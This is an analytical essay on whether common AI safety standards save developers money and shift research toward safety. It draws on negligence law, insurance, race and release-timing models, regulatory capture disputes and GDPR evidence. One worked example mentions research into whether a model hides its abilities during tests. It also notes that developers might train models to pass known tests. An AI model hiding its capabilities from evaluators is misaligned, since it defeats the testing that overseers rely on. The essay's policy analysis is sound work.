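A developer also has to defend its decisions to its board, insurers and customers, and to a court if someone is hurt. It can do so by showing that it met a recognised standard, if one exists; otherwise it may have to justify each choice from scratch.

In an American negligence case, the injured person has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. A jury usually decides what a reasonably careful person would have done. An industry's usual practice, which lawyers call custom, is evidence of what counts as reasonable care, and a written standard can be a convenient record of that custom.

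Following industry custom does not settle whether a firm was negligent, though. The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper* from 1932, about tugboats that had no radio receivers and so missed reports of a coming storm. Not all tug crews carried radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owners negligent, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device.

Courts still follow this approach. In *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, Hurwitz and Lu (2026) examined 107 cases that discussed industry standards and found that compliance was almost never conclusive and that a breach was rarely enough on its own to establish liability. They gathered the cases by keyword search and drafted the survey with help from ChatGPT, so the survey is a better guide to how courts reason than to how often each side wins.

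According to an article in Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, courts generally treat a failure to follow safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. A common standard may therefore make it harder for a developer that falls short of it to defend a negligence claim, since the plaintiff's lawyers no longer have to work out what the developer should have done.

The value of compliance also depends on the claim and the state. In Michigan and Texas, complying with certain standards creates a legal presumption that the manufacturer is not liable, although plaintiffs overcame the presumption in a Texas case against Toyota. In Pennsylvania, a manufacturer defending some design-defect claims can't tell the jury that its product met industry standards, because the state's courts want the jury to consider the product rather than how carefully the company behaved.

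Doctors and lawyers get more protection from custom. A court will normally find that a doctor took enough care if she followed an accepted medical practice, even if other doctors disagree with it. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, argues that this rule may suit AI better than the ordinary one, because practices are changing quickly and experts disagree about them. An industry standard would be worth much more to developers under that rule. But courts have mostly limited the rule to established professions, and AI developers don't need a licence to practise.

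Hurwitz and Lu expect early AI standards to carry less weight than older ones in other industries. Custom deserves respect mainly because it reflects what an industry has learned from long experience, including accidents, and AI developers have had little time to learn. They think expert witnesses will be the first to use AI standards, to explain to a jury what a competent developer does.

Citing an industry standard may do little to help a defendant, as a lawsuit over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot shows. As evidence that its system required the driver's constant supervision, Tesla wanted to cite a standard that classifies levels of driving automation. The judge allowed this over the plaintiffs' objection, but in 2025 the jury still ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million. The standard does not specify how to make systems safe, so one that did might have helped Tesla more.

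Even if a common standard is only weak evidence of reasonable care, it can save money when courts have no clear alternative. The United States has no single authoritative standard of care for AI, and Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, expects courts to piece one together from industry practice, companies' own policies, voluntary frameworks and expert testimony. Each side in a lawsuit has to pay lawyers and experts to argue over these sources. Fathom, an AI policy organisation, worries that the idea of reasonable care could hamper innovation without making society much safer. A common standard would give both sides a starting point, and a developer's board could use the same document before any harm occurred.

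### Insurers and customers

Cihon wrote that standards can protect firms in lawsuits and lower their insurance premiums. His main source for both claims was a master's thesis he had co-written on cybersecurity certification, so the claims were plausible for AI but not established.

Since then, a start-up called AIUC has built a business on the idea. It wrote AIUC-1, a standard for AI systems, and sells audits and insurance along with it. Its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that systems passing the audit could get better insurance terms, much as drivers pay less to insure a car with airbags. According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, the audit puts a system through thousands of simulated attacks, and the first public customer was ElevenLabs, which generates artificial voices.

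Most of the market does not yet work this way. According to the same article, technology companies can add AI cover to an ordinary liability policy without having their AI assessed. An expert quoted in IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* could not confirm that insurers treat good AI governance as a decisive criterion. Until more of them do, a developer can't count on a certificate to pay for itself through lower premiums.

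Large customers already use standards to save themselves work. According to Cihon, managers at the US Department of Defense can cite an engineering standard when they invite bids, write it into the contract and judge the supplier against it. A supplier with the right certificate may have to answer fewer separate questionnaires. Standards help much less with research in this way, because customers don't buy it.

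### When the savings shrink

These savings all depend on a standard that firms can understand and apply. In the five-firm example, the saving disappears if each firm has to spend $14 million, rather than $4 million, working out how the standard applies to its own models. Vague guidance is also worth much less to a firm deciding whether to invest. The firm's average gain falls from $30 million to $10 million if it reads the guidance correctly only three times in four, and to zero if it does so only five times in eight.

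Existing AI guidance is often vague. Choi cites the AI Risk Management Framework, in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology lists broad principles such as safety, fairness and privacy. The institute leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to "human judgment" and acknowledges a "current lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods". A firm that adopts the framework gets a useful list of topics but still has to develop its own tests.

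Conflicting standards can cancel the saving as well. Suppose two bodies each spend $30 million writing a standard for the same risk, and each of the five firms spends $4 million adapting to each standard. The total is $100 million, the same as the firms would have spent alone. *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026) describes AI governance as a patchwork in which standards bodies, industry groups and governments make overlapping demands. Rival standards can also raise legal costs, because each side in a lawsuit can hire an expert who prefers a different standard.

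The conflict may be milder among American state laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS of laws and bills up to June 2026, found that the strictest state proposals had failed and that more modest ones, which mirror existing industry practices, had become law. Such laws cost fairly little to obey, but they also save the leading firms little, since those firms had already paid to develop the practices.

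International trade rules are unlikely to resolve conflicts over research. Members of the World Trade Organization are supposed to base their product regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. Cihon notes that this duty covers only products and the processes for making them, so it would not help spread a standard for fundamental AI research.

The hardest problem is that the science may be too young. Khan notes that loss of control has no accepted measure, so firms can't share the cost of setting a good threshold for it. A committee could choose a number anyway, but if it turned out to be wrong, the firms would pay to meet it and then pay again to meet its replacement.

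Choi sees some reason for optimism because the most capable models all use deep neural networks with a narrow range of designs, and fairly few people have the skills and money to build them. Developers therefore probably agree on many methods already, which should make it easier to write common tests for today's models, though a committee would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

### Writing the process before the threshold

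Supporters reply that a standard can be useful without a threshold. A committee can first agree on who reviews a risky experiment, which tests the firm runs at each stage, who can stop the work and what records the firm keeps. It can add thresholds later, as the science improves.

Engineers have long worked this way under "functional safety" standards, following a set process to identify what could go wrong with a system and reduce the risk to a tolerable level. A general standard covers electronic systems, and adapted versions cover cars and nuclear plants. An employee of a company developing self-driving cars told Cihon that every team there had a safety strategy citing the standard. But Cihon knew of no precedent for a standard on how to conduct fundamental research, so AI developers would have to adapt a method designed for products.

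A process standard could help a firm in court even before anyone agrees on thresholds. Hurwitz and Lu expect lawyers in AI cases to argue about whether the developer had a defensible safety process at all, and a firm with good records would have an answer. However, the process would have to cover the danger in question. A company that sells chatbots to teenagers would get little credit for a careful review that never considered self-harm. A firm that skips steps in its own process also gives the other side evidence against it.

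Firms could therefore save on designing and defending reviews, even while the science is young. A process standard helps much less for the manager who is about to commit $100 million. She can complete every step and still face even odds that a regulator will bar the work. To remove that uncertainty, somebody with authority has to give her a decision before she spends the money. Research ethics committees do this for studies on human subjects, judging each proposal in advance, usually without a numerical threshold.

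## The case that common standards move private research toward safety

People who expect standards to change the direction of research rely on an argument about competition. A developer that moves money from capability to safety on its own falls behind rivals that do not, but if a rule makes every developer do the same, none falls behind. This argument is separate from the claim that standards make it cheaper for firms to judge their research. Cheaper judgments will not necessarily lead a firm to do safer research, and clear guidance may even lead it to start risky projects it would otherwise have avoided.

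Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues that standards can give companies a commercial reason to do safety research. If a company must show that a powerful model is safe before releasing it, safety research helps it bring the model to market, and the sales are part of the return on that research. Without the rule, the company could make the same sales without doing the research.

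### The cost of being careful alone

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield made the competition argument early, in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), when all three were at OpenAI. They noted that a careful developer has to pay for testing, data and safety research. It may also have to accept a worse product, such as a self-driving car with a speed limit, or turn down profitable work. Delay could be even more damaging, because the first firm to market can secure scarce chips, data and researchers before its rivals and win users who later find it hard to switch.

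Each firm might therefore want the whole industry to be careful but still cut corners itself, because it can't rely on the others. Economists call this a collective action problem. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary for general readers, imagines a company that rushes out an image-recognition model after limited testing because it fears losing its niche. The summary proposes that developers keep competing but all take proper precautions.

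Askell and colleagues thought firms would cooperate more readily if they trusted one another, had a lot to gain together and would all suffer from a failure. It also helps if a firm has little to gain by cheating and little to lose when another firm cheats. A standard that firms must meet to enter a market can reduce what a firm loses when others cheat. OpenAI gives the example of the EU's restrictions on lead solder in electronics. A manufacturer that switched to lead-free solder had little to lose if a competitor didn't, since the competitor couldn't sell its products in the EU.

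An enforced standard for releasing AI models could protect careful developers in the same way. It would protect them less during research, because a rival could train a dangerous model in private and use it to speed up its own work without selling it.

The argument also depends on how much a firm gains from being first. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that late entrants sometimes do better, because they can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. To analyse a pessimistic case, they also assumed that firms care only about profit, though they did not believe this.

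### A race between two firms

Suppose two firms each divide a research budget of 1 between speed and safety. A firm that spends x on speed has 1 − x left for safety. It wins a prize worth V with a probability equal to its share of the two firms' total spending on speed. If it wins, it keeps the prize with probability 1 − x, since a firm that neglects safety is more likely to have an accident that ruins its product. If its rival spends y on speed, the firm's expected winnings are V × x/(x + y) × (1 − x).

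In equilibrium, neither firm can do better by changing its own split. Spending slightly more on speed raises a firm's chance of winning but lowers its chance of keeping the prize. When both firms spend the same share x on speed, these two effects balance at 1/(2x) = 1/(1 − x), so x = 1/3. Each firm then has a one-half chance of winning and a two-thirds chance of keeping what it wins, so its expected payoff is 0.333V.

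Suppose a common standard caps each firm's spending on speed at 0.2. Each firm still wins half the time, but the winner now keeps the prize with probability 0.8, so each firm expects 0.4V. Safety spending rises from 67% of the budget to 80%. Both firms gain, because much of each firm's earlier spending on speed only cancelled out the other's.

But each firm now has a reason to cheat. If one obeys the cap, the other does best by secretly spending about 0.29 on speed, which gives it 0.42V. The honest firm gets 0.327V, slightly less than it would have expected with no cap. If the prize is $100 billion, cheating is worth about $2 billion. Inspectors who caught half of all cheats would have to fine each one more than $4 billion to remove the incentive.

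A stricter cap is worth more to the firms if they all obey it, but it also makes cheating more attractive. With a cap of 0.05, each firm expects 0.475V if all obey, while a firm that cheats alone can expect 0.64V.

A firm could instead announce its own limit and hope that its rival slows down too. If it credibly commits to spending 0.28 on speed, its rival's best response is to reduce spending from 0.33 to 0.32. The firm's expected winnings rise only to 0.337V, while the rival, which made no commitment, expects 0.363V. If the firm cut its spending to 0.2 on its own, it would expect to win less than if it had set no limit.

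In equilibrium, each of n firms spends a share x = (n − 1)/(2n − 1) of its budget on speed. That share is 40% with three firms and 47% with ten, so the share spent on safety falls as the number of firms grows.

The example leaves out harm to outsiders, and including it would strengthen the case for a cap. The example also assumes that delay has no downside, which makes a cap look better than it is. Finally, firms in the example can spend money only on speed or safety research, so any limit on speed moves money into safety research, whereas real firms could spend it on other things.

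### How many firms are racing

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) analyse a fuller model of this kind in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. Firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of mental work at or above human level. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. In the model, firms place enormous value on being first, and a catastrophe would hurt all of them, whichever one caused it.

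If more firms share the same total resources, they devote more of those resources to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

The model also has a critical market size, below which a firm expects to gain on balance from achieving AGI. In larger markets, achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the firms, but they race anyway. Dziuda explained in a 2026 article from the Harris School of Public Policy, where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it might as well try to win.

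Suppose two firms could each build a system that has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, whoever builds it. The firm that builds it first gains $200 billion if there is no catastrophe, and a catastrophe costs each firm $300 billion. The winner loses $50 billion on average, so a firm with no rivals would not build it. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, a firm that stays out expects to lose $150 billion, while a firm that joins the race with an even chance of winning expects to lose only $100 billion, so it joins. A rule that stopped both firms would save each $100 billion on average.

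Bueno de Mesquita told the Harris School of Public Policy that firms may support common rules because such rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. Firms need not be acting for the public good to support them. This may help explain why some AI executives warn about the technology, ask for regulation and keep investing in it.

In this model, a standard that is expensive to meet might raise the risk of catastrophe in a small industry by using up firms' resources. Extra resources for each firm always bring AGI forward, but their effect on risk reverses at the critical market size. With few competitors, better-funded firms can make AGI safer because they can afford more safety work alongside their capability research. Frontier AI is a small industry, but nobody has measured the critical size.

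The effect of adding firms also depends on how the race works. In an earlier model, Polborn (2025) found that the danger arises once there are two competitors, and that adding more makes the race less reckless. In that model, the most reckless competitor alone determines whether a given level of activity is an equilibrium. Competition creates the danger in both models, but extra competitors make it worse in only one, so the case for binding every firm to common standards is stronger than the case for reducing the number of firms.

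### Releasing early or waiting

Competition can also affect when firms release a product. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) considers two firms whose products may be unsafe. Each can release its product now or test it privately for a period first. Testing never flags a safe product as unsafe, but it may miss an unsafe one. Release shows for certain whether a product is safe, and the firm can withdraw it after an accident. If the product is safe, a firm that released first keeps more than half the market when its rival enters. The two products may also be similar, so that an accident with one is evidence that the other is unsafe.

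To illustrate with their formulas, suppose there is a 50% chance that both products are safe and a 50% chance that neither is. The market for a safe product is worth $10 billion in each of two periods, and an unsafe release costs $12 billion in liability. Firms in the market together split the profit or liability equally, unless one has a head start. The table shows each firm's expected profit in billions of dollars.

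| What the firms do | Early firm keeps 80% of the market; perfect test | Early firm keeps 65%; perfect test | Early firm keeps 55%; test catches 89% of unsafe products |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both wait | 2.5 each | 2.5 each | 1.9 each |
| One releases early | 3.0 for the early firm, 1.0 for the other | 2.25 for the early firm, 1.75 for the other | 1.75 for the early firm, 2.25 for the other |
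| Both release early | 2.0 each | 2.0 each | 2.0 each |

When the early firm keeps 80% of the market, each firm earns more by releasing early, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release early and earn $2 billion, although they would earn $2.5 billion if both waited. This is a race to the bottom, and the firms would not keep a promise to wait unless there were a penalty for breaking it.

When the early firm keeps 65%, a firm prefers to wait if it is confident that its rival will wait too. If it expects its rival to release early, it releases early too, out of what Choi and colleagues call the "fear of missing out". A common standard might work here even without a penalty, because each firm needs only some assurance that the other will wait.

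When the early firm keeps only 55% and the test is imperfect, both firms wait, because each wants the other to release first and reveal whether the products are safe. They earn $1.9 billion each, but would each earn $2 billion if both released early. Choi and colleagues call this "insufficient entry". A rule that delays release would not help these firms, since they already wait longer than is best for them.

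The public may still benefit from the delay. Choi and colleagues find that if an accident would do very great harm to society, and the near and later periods matter about equally, society does best when neither firm releases early.

Choi and colleagues also find that a race to the bottom becomes more likely as the first-mover advantage grows and the firms' products become more alike. This is a reason to word standards carefully, since one that pushed every developer toward the same design could strengthen the pressure to release early. They would first set liability at a level that aligns the firms' joint interest with society's, and then reduce first-mover advantages, for instance by supporting open models. They think direct regulation may be justified if those measures are not enough.

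Their model supports a common rule on the timing of release. They acknowledge in their conclusion that the model leaves out how much firms invest in safety, so it can't show that such a rule would increase safety research.

### What the market already rewards

One objection is that firms already have good reasons to make their products safe. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) gives this objection some support. In Tsoy's model, one company provides a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The language model reduces the agencies' costs but sometimes makes expensive mistakes, such as giving bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

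An agency that trains its chatbot to make fewer mistakes has lower costs and can take business from the others. The agencies therefore tend to invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profit. In the two-firm race, by contrast, the chance to take a prize from a rival led firms to neglect safety.

The company that provides the AI model has weaker incentives to invest in safety. Its safety work helps every agency, but it recovers only part of the benefit through the access fees it negotiates, so it may invest too little. This result matters most for frontier developers, since they are usually the providers. Tsoy finds that a minimum safety level would raise investment by providers and their business customers, although a very strict one could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. In an earlier model by other researchers, weak rules could reduce safety investment.

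Tsoy's results apply to fairly minor errors that firms can reduce with more training data, not to catastrophes. A travel agency soon finds out if its chatbot misleads customers, but it has no similar way to learn that the underlying model might one day help someone build a weapon, and most of the harm from that would fall on other people.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead firms to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident, but that frontier developers are neglecting research into rare catastrophes. It cites reports of leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites major laboratories that have shut down safety teams. These are signs of neglect, but a firm can close a team and move its work elsewhere, and neither sign shows how much firms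 spend on safety or how much more they would spend under a common rule.

A standard could add much more safety research by requiring work on dangers that customers can't see than by covering only the reliability they already pay for, which would probably add little.

### Slowing down is not the same as doing more safety research

A rule can delay a model without giving the developer any reason to study its safety. Suppose a new model will earn $10 million a day, and its developer could spend $200 million on research into whether the model hides its abilities during tests. A fixed 30-day wait costs the firm $300 million in lost sales whether it does the research or not. Now suppose the firm may release the model as soon as it has good evidence that the model is safe, and the research would bring the release forward by 60 days. The research would then bring in $600 million of extra sales, three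 times what it costs.

That is Karnofsky's incentive, and its strength depends on what counts as evidence. If the developer can satisfy the rule more cheaply by training the model to do well on a known set of tests, it will probably spend its money on that. If nobody knows what evidence would be good enough, the developer can't tell whether the research will pay off. Once the developer has passed, the rule gives it no reason to keep improving safety unless the requirements rise for the next model.

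*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) shows how much a rule on speed can differ from a rule on safety effort. In its model, three labs divide their computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the baseline, each lab puts 50% of its computing power into capability research and 5% into safety research, and the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan took the length of the period and the chance of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the results are illustrations and not forecasts.

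Suppose a rule makes every lab devote 25% of its computing power to safety. Development becomes less dangerous, so the labs have less reason to hold back on capability research. They raise its share to 75%, using computing power that had served their customers, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%.

If the labs instead follow a common rule on speed, set to maximise their joint payoff, they cut capability research to 0.06% of their computing power. The period stretches to 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6%. Safety research still gets 5% of the computing power, and almost all the freed capacity goes to serving customers. The risk falls because safety researchers have more time before the most capable models arrive.

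Under the speed rule, safety's share of combined capability and safety research rises from 9% to 99%, although no lab gives safety a larger part of its computing power. Identifying a real shift toward safety therefore requires knowing how much each lab spends on safety as well as how the research budget is divided.

Gan also finds that one lab acting alone can do fairly little to reduce the risk. If it slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their capability research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what the common rule achieves. The common rule has less of an advantage when the baseline risk is lower. With a baseline risk of 25%, it lowers the risk by 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main case.

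The two-firm race model assumes that every dollar a firm doesn't spend on speed goes to safety, whereas Gan's model fixes safety's share of spending, so a speed rule can't raise it. Gan's model is more realistic in that its labs have customers to serve, but a real developer with idle capability researchers might well move some of them to safety work. None of these economists tested a model against firms' actual research budgets.

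By this reasoning, the White House accord would do little to slow the race, because it provides for safety audits but does not limit speed. Gan expects that the audits could still lower the risk by increasing safety effort, although the labs would offset part of that reduction by racing faster.

Of the standards now in force, the EU's code of practice comes closest to what Karnofsky describes. Signatories must halt work on a model whose risk they find unacceptable, so research that lowers the risk has clear commercial value. But signatories also set their own risk tiers, so a developer can sometimes get the same model to market more cheaply by arguing for a more generous tier, unless the AI Office objects.

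## The case that common standards burden smaller firms and slow research

In most economic models of the AI race, firms are identical, so a common rule costs each the same share of its budget. Real developers differ enormously in size, so a rule that takes up a tiny share of one developer's budget may be too expensive for another.

Those who make this objection include smaller laboratories, developers of open-weight models (models that anyone can download, modify and run), the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia, and analysts who favour free markets. Some worry mainly about cost, while others fear regulatory capture, in which the largest developers shape the rules to suit themselves.

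### The same bill for firms of different sizes

Suppose a standard requires every developer to spend $10 million a year on safety tests. The tests would take 0.1% of a large developer's $10 billion research budget and 20% of a small developer's $50 million budget. The small developer would have $40 million left for research, so the large developer could spend about 250 times as much as it, up from 200 times before the rule.

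The burden falls more evenly on large and small firms when costs rise with the number of models tested. However, a large developer that tests ten models a year at $10 million each pays $100 million, which is still only 1% of its budget. Some tests also cost about the same for every firm. For example, a trial of whether a model helps novices with biology needs about as many participants at a small laboratory as at a large one.

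A standard that requires only an audit would probably cost less than ten million dollars. Based on the estimates in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a basic audit would cost about 1% of the small developer's budget, and one with continuous access and specialised checks could cost 10%.

An incumbent can profit from a rule that costs it money. If a standard costs a large developer $100 million a year but keeps out a rival that would have taken $300 million of its annual profits, the developer is $200 million a year better off. Critics are therefore suspicious when leading firms ask for regulation. However, a firm might ask for the same rule because it sincerely wants to stop competition from eroding safety, so the request is poor evidence of motive.

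### What the EU's AI Act was expected to cost

Much of the argument over the cost of AI rules goes back to *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe* (Renda et al., 2021), which the European Commission paid for while preparing the AI Act. Renda and colleagues listed the tasks the law might require, estimated the hours each would take and multiplied by a standard wage. For a high-risk system that cost €170,000 to develop, they put compliance at about €29,000 a year, or 17% of that amount, a figure critics still quote.

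The study also estimated the cost of a quality management system, the written procedures a provider of high-risk AI uses to control its own work. Setting one up from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it would cost about €71,000 a year. A set-up cost of €330,000 is about a sixth of the annual budget of a start-up with €2 million a year to spend, but negligible for Google.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the draft law, used these figures to reach a much larger total. In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), it estimated that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years, and a small firm with a high-risk system up to €400,000. The centre belongs to a foundation that takes money from technology companies.

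Researchers who worked on the Commission's study objected to this use of it. They said that the 17% figure applied only to a firm that did none of the required work already, that most AI systems would not count as high-risk, and that many firms already had a quality management system. They were probably right, but the last point applies more to an established maker of medical devices than to a new firm with no procedures to build on.

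All these figures are forecasts, based on assumed hours, for products such as hiring software. They are of little use for estimating a frontier developer's costs, which would come mainly from evaluations, security and delay.

### How a standard can favour today's methods

A standard that prescribes a method helps the firms that already use it. Suppose developers must monitor how customers use a model and cut off anyone who misuses it. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can do this, but an open-weight developer can't, because its users have their own copies. If the standard instead set a maximum risk of misuse, the open-weight developer could at least try another method, such as removing dangerous material from the training data.

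Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter whose first signatories included Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face, asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition". It argues that open models let many more researchers find and repair flaws, while a few closed models would be single points of failure. But it concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. A rule that burdens open models may therefore be a response to a real danger rather than an attempt at regulatory capture.

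The dispute over open models is not simply between small firms and large ones. The letter eventually had 235 signatories, including Amazon and OpenAI (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

Standards can also discourage research that existing tests do not fit. Suppose a firm can choose between two projects that each cost $20 million. The conventional one will return $30 million. The unusual one has a one-in-five chance of returning $200 million, or $40 million on average, so the firm prefers it. A standard then requires tests, which cost $2 million for the conventional project and $15 million for the unusual one, because the firm has to invent the tests for the unusual project. The expected profit is now $8 million for the conventional project and $5 million for the unusual one, so the firm chooses the conventional project.

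| | No standard | Tests due before research starts | Tests due only before release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional project, expected profit | $10 million | $8 million | $8 million |
| Unusual project, expected profit | $20 million | $5 million | $17 million |

If the tests are due before the research starts, the firm switches to the conventional project. If they are due only before release, the firm still prefers the unusual project, because it pays for the new tests only if that project succeeds. Rules on research are therefore more likely than rules on release to discourage unusual research.

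The "proven" reactors that Bryan and Teodoridis criticise may be an example. In AI, though, a standard could also deter the more dangerous kind of research. A rule that developers must be able to read a model's reasoning would discourage designs that reason without words, which some safety researchers would welcome.

### Who writes the rules

The most detailed accusation of capture comes from Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere. In *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, which Cohere published in September 2026, he accepts that AI needs guardrails and says the dispute is over who writes them. He accuses the leading American firms of using fear to "bend competition rules" and dictate terms to everyone else.

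Gomez's main precedent is the credit-rating agencies. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission needed reliable bond ratings for its rules on capital, so it gave three firms an official designation. It published no criteria for how other firms could qualify, and 25 years later there were still three. Bond issuers paid for the ratings, and the agencies later gave top ratings to securities built on subprime mortgages. Gomez also cites the antitrust waiver that European car makers lobbied for in 1985. They argued that complex, safety-critical machines required control over who sold and serviced them.

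The rating agencies are a fairly good comparison for the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would certify outside auditors. Published certification criteria would deal with the closed list, but they would not stop a developer from choosing and paying its own auditor.

Gomez has a commercial interest in this argument too. After its planned merger with the German firm Aleph Alpha, Cohere will be worth around $20 billion, according to Fortune (2026). In the same article, he says that leaders and AI executives at the G7 largely agreed that democracies should coordinate on standards. He objects to a few American companies writing the rules, which is compatible with common standards written by a broader group.

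Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg made a similar complaint to President Trump in separate meetings, according to *젠슨황·머스크, AI 빅3 주도 '민간 감독 기구' 설립 무산시켜* (정, 2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report. They reportedly warned that an industry-funded regulator would concentrate influence in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. None of the three men runs a small company, so they may have been more concerned about their rivals' power than about start-ups.

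The planned authority would also differ from its model, the brokers' regulator FINRA. The Next Web's *Every binding AI review Washington has proposed has come back voluntary* notes that more than 3,000 firms fund FINRA, that some of them have representatives on its board, and that it has little to do with approving new products. One member could much more easily dominate an AI body that began with three, and that body's main job would be testing products before release. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, derided the idea as "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices where drivers queue for licences.

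Zuckerberg and Huang also doubt that a common rule is needed. Zuckerberg wrote that people won't want agents that fail to do what they ask, so developers have "a strong natural incentive" to align their models. Meta delayed its own Muse agent over safety concerns without asking rivals to do the same. Huang said that a company should pause if its product isn't safe and otherwise "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). The incentive they describe is weaker when the product harms people who never bought it.

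In an August essay, Zuckerberg argued that a delay of even one month could put American leadership at risk, but he did not estimate what such a delay would cost. He asked for close collaboration with the government instead of a "rigid process and review timeline". Citizen Digital's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* points out that flexible rules for open models would give Meta an advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic.

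Some on the political left share the fear of regulatory capture found in business and on the right. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, an article in the left-leaning New Republic, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

### The framework that outsiders could not read

In August 2026, smaller developers had a grievance over how the White House shared its voluntary testing framework. On 3 August, the White House said it had completed the framework, which Trump's June executive order had called for. Officials presented it to invited companies the next day, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the government did not intend to publish it. Firms that were not invited did not know what it contained.

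Access to the framework only partly followed company size. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before that meeting either, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that "a variety of smaller companies" attended alongside the large ones. But Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, cited a source who said that only a handful of firms were in the room when officials discussed the framework itself. The large developers knew the contents after the meeting, while most small ones had to rely on leaks.

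Nolan reconstructed the framework's contents from reports and sources. The framework applies to closed models that are state of the art and present a national security risk, but a source told her officials had not clearly defined either term. Developers submit a model when it is nearly ready for release. The review can last up to 30 days, during which the model stays in a high-security environment and even the developer's staff have limited access to it.

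That last condition could slow research as well as sales. Developers use their unreleased models to write code and run experiments, and a month without the best one would delay that work. The delay would probably be worse for a laboratory with a single strong model than for one with several.

The framework seems to leave out open-weight models, which spares their developers the review. Some of those developers feared the exemption anyway, because customers might prefer closed models that the government had approved. Before the framework existed, closed models already had about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, according to research cited in Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence*. The exemption was also not secure, because officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

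Free-market analysts objected strongly to the testing framework. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, called it a "de facto licensing regime". In *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) accepted that some test details should stay secret because attackers could use them, but saw no such reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for passing. If these are hidden, outsiders can't tell whether a firm passed because its model was safe or because the firm had friends in government.

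Londoño (2026) was much more favorable to the White House accord, calling it "in many ways a positive step" in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. So in August he was objecting more to secrecy and state discretion than to standards that firms adopt themselves.

### What happened after the EU's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, provides better evidence on how a broad technology rule affects small firms. It took effect in May 2018 and applied, with a few exceptions, to firms of every size.

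Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. They found that GDPR, the EU's privacy law, drove out about a third of the available apps, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. In their model of the app market, the law eventually cut both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third. The drop in new apps matters most for innovation, because nobody can tell in advance which will succeed. The study did not put a value on the privacy users gained, and its comparison over time may pick up other changes in the store.

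In the working paper *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018) compared technology ventures in the EU and the United States before and after the GDPR took effect. They found that, relative to the United States, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%. Some of that money may have moved to American firms, which would exaggerate the gap without reducing investment worldwide. The figures also cover only the first months after the law took effect.

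The effect on concentration was smaller and mostly temporary. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked which outside suppliers of web technology, such as advertising and analytics services, more than 27,000 popular websites used. A week after the law took effect, the websites were using 15% fewer of these suppliers for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so concentration rose by 17%, mainly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. Both changes had faded by the end of 2018, except among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely.

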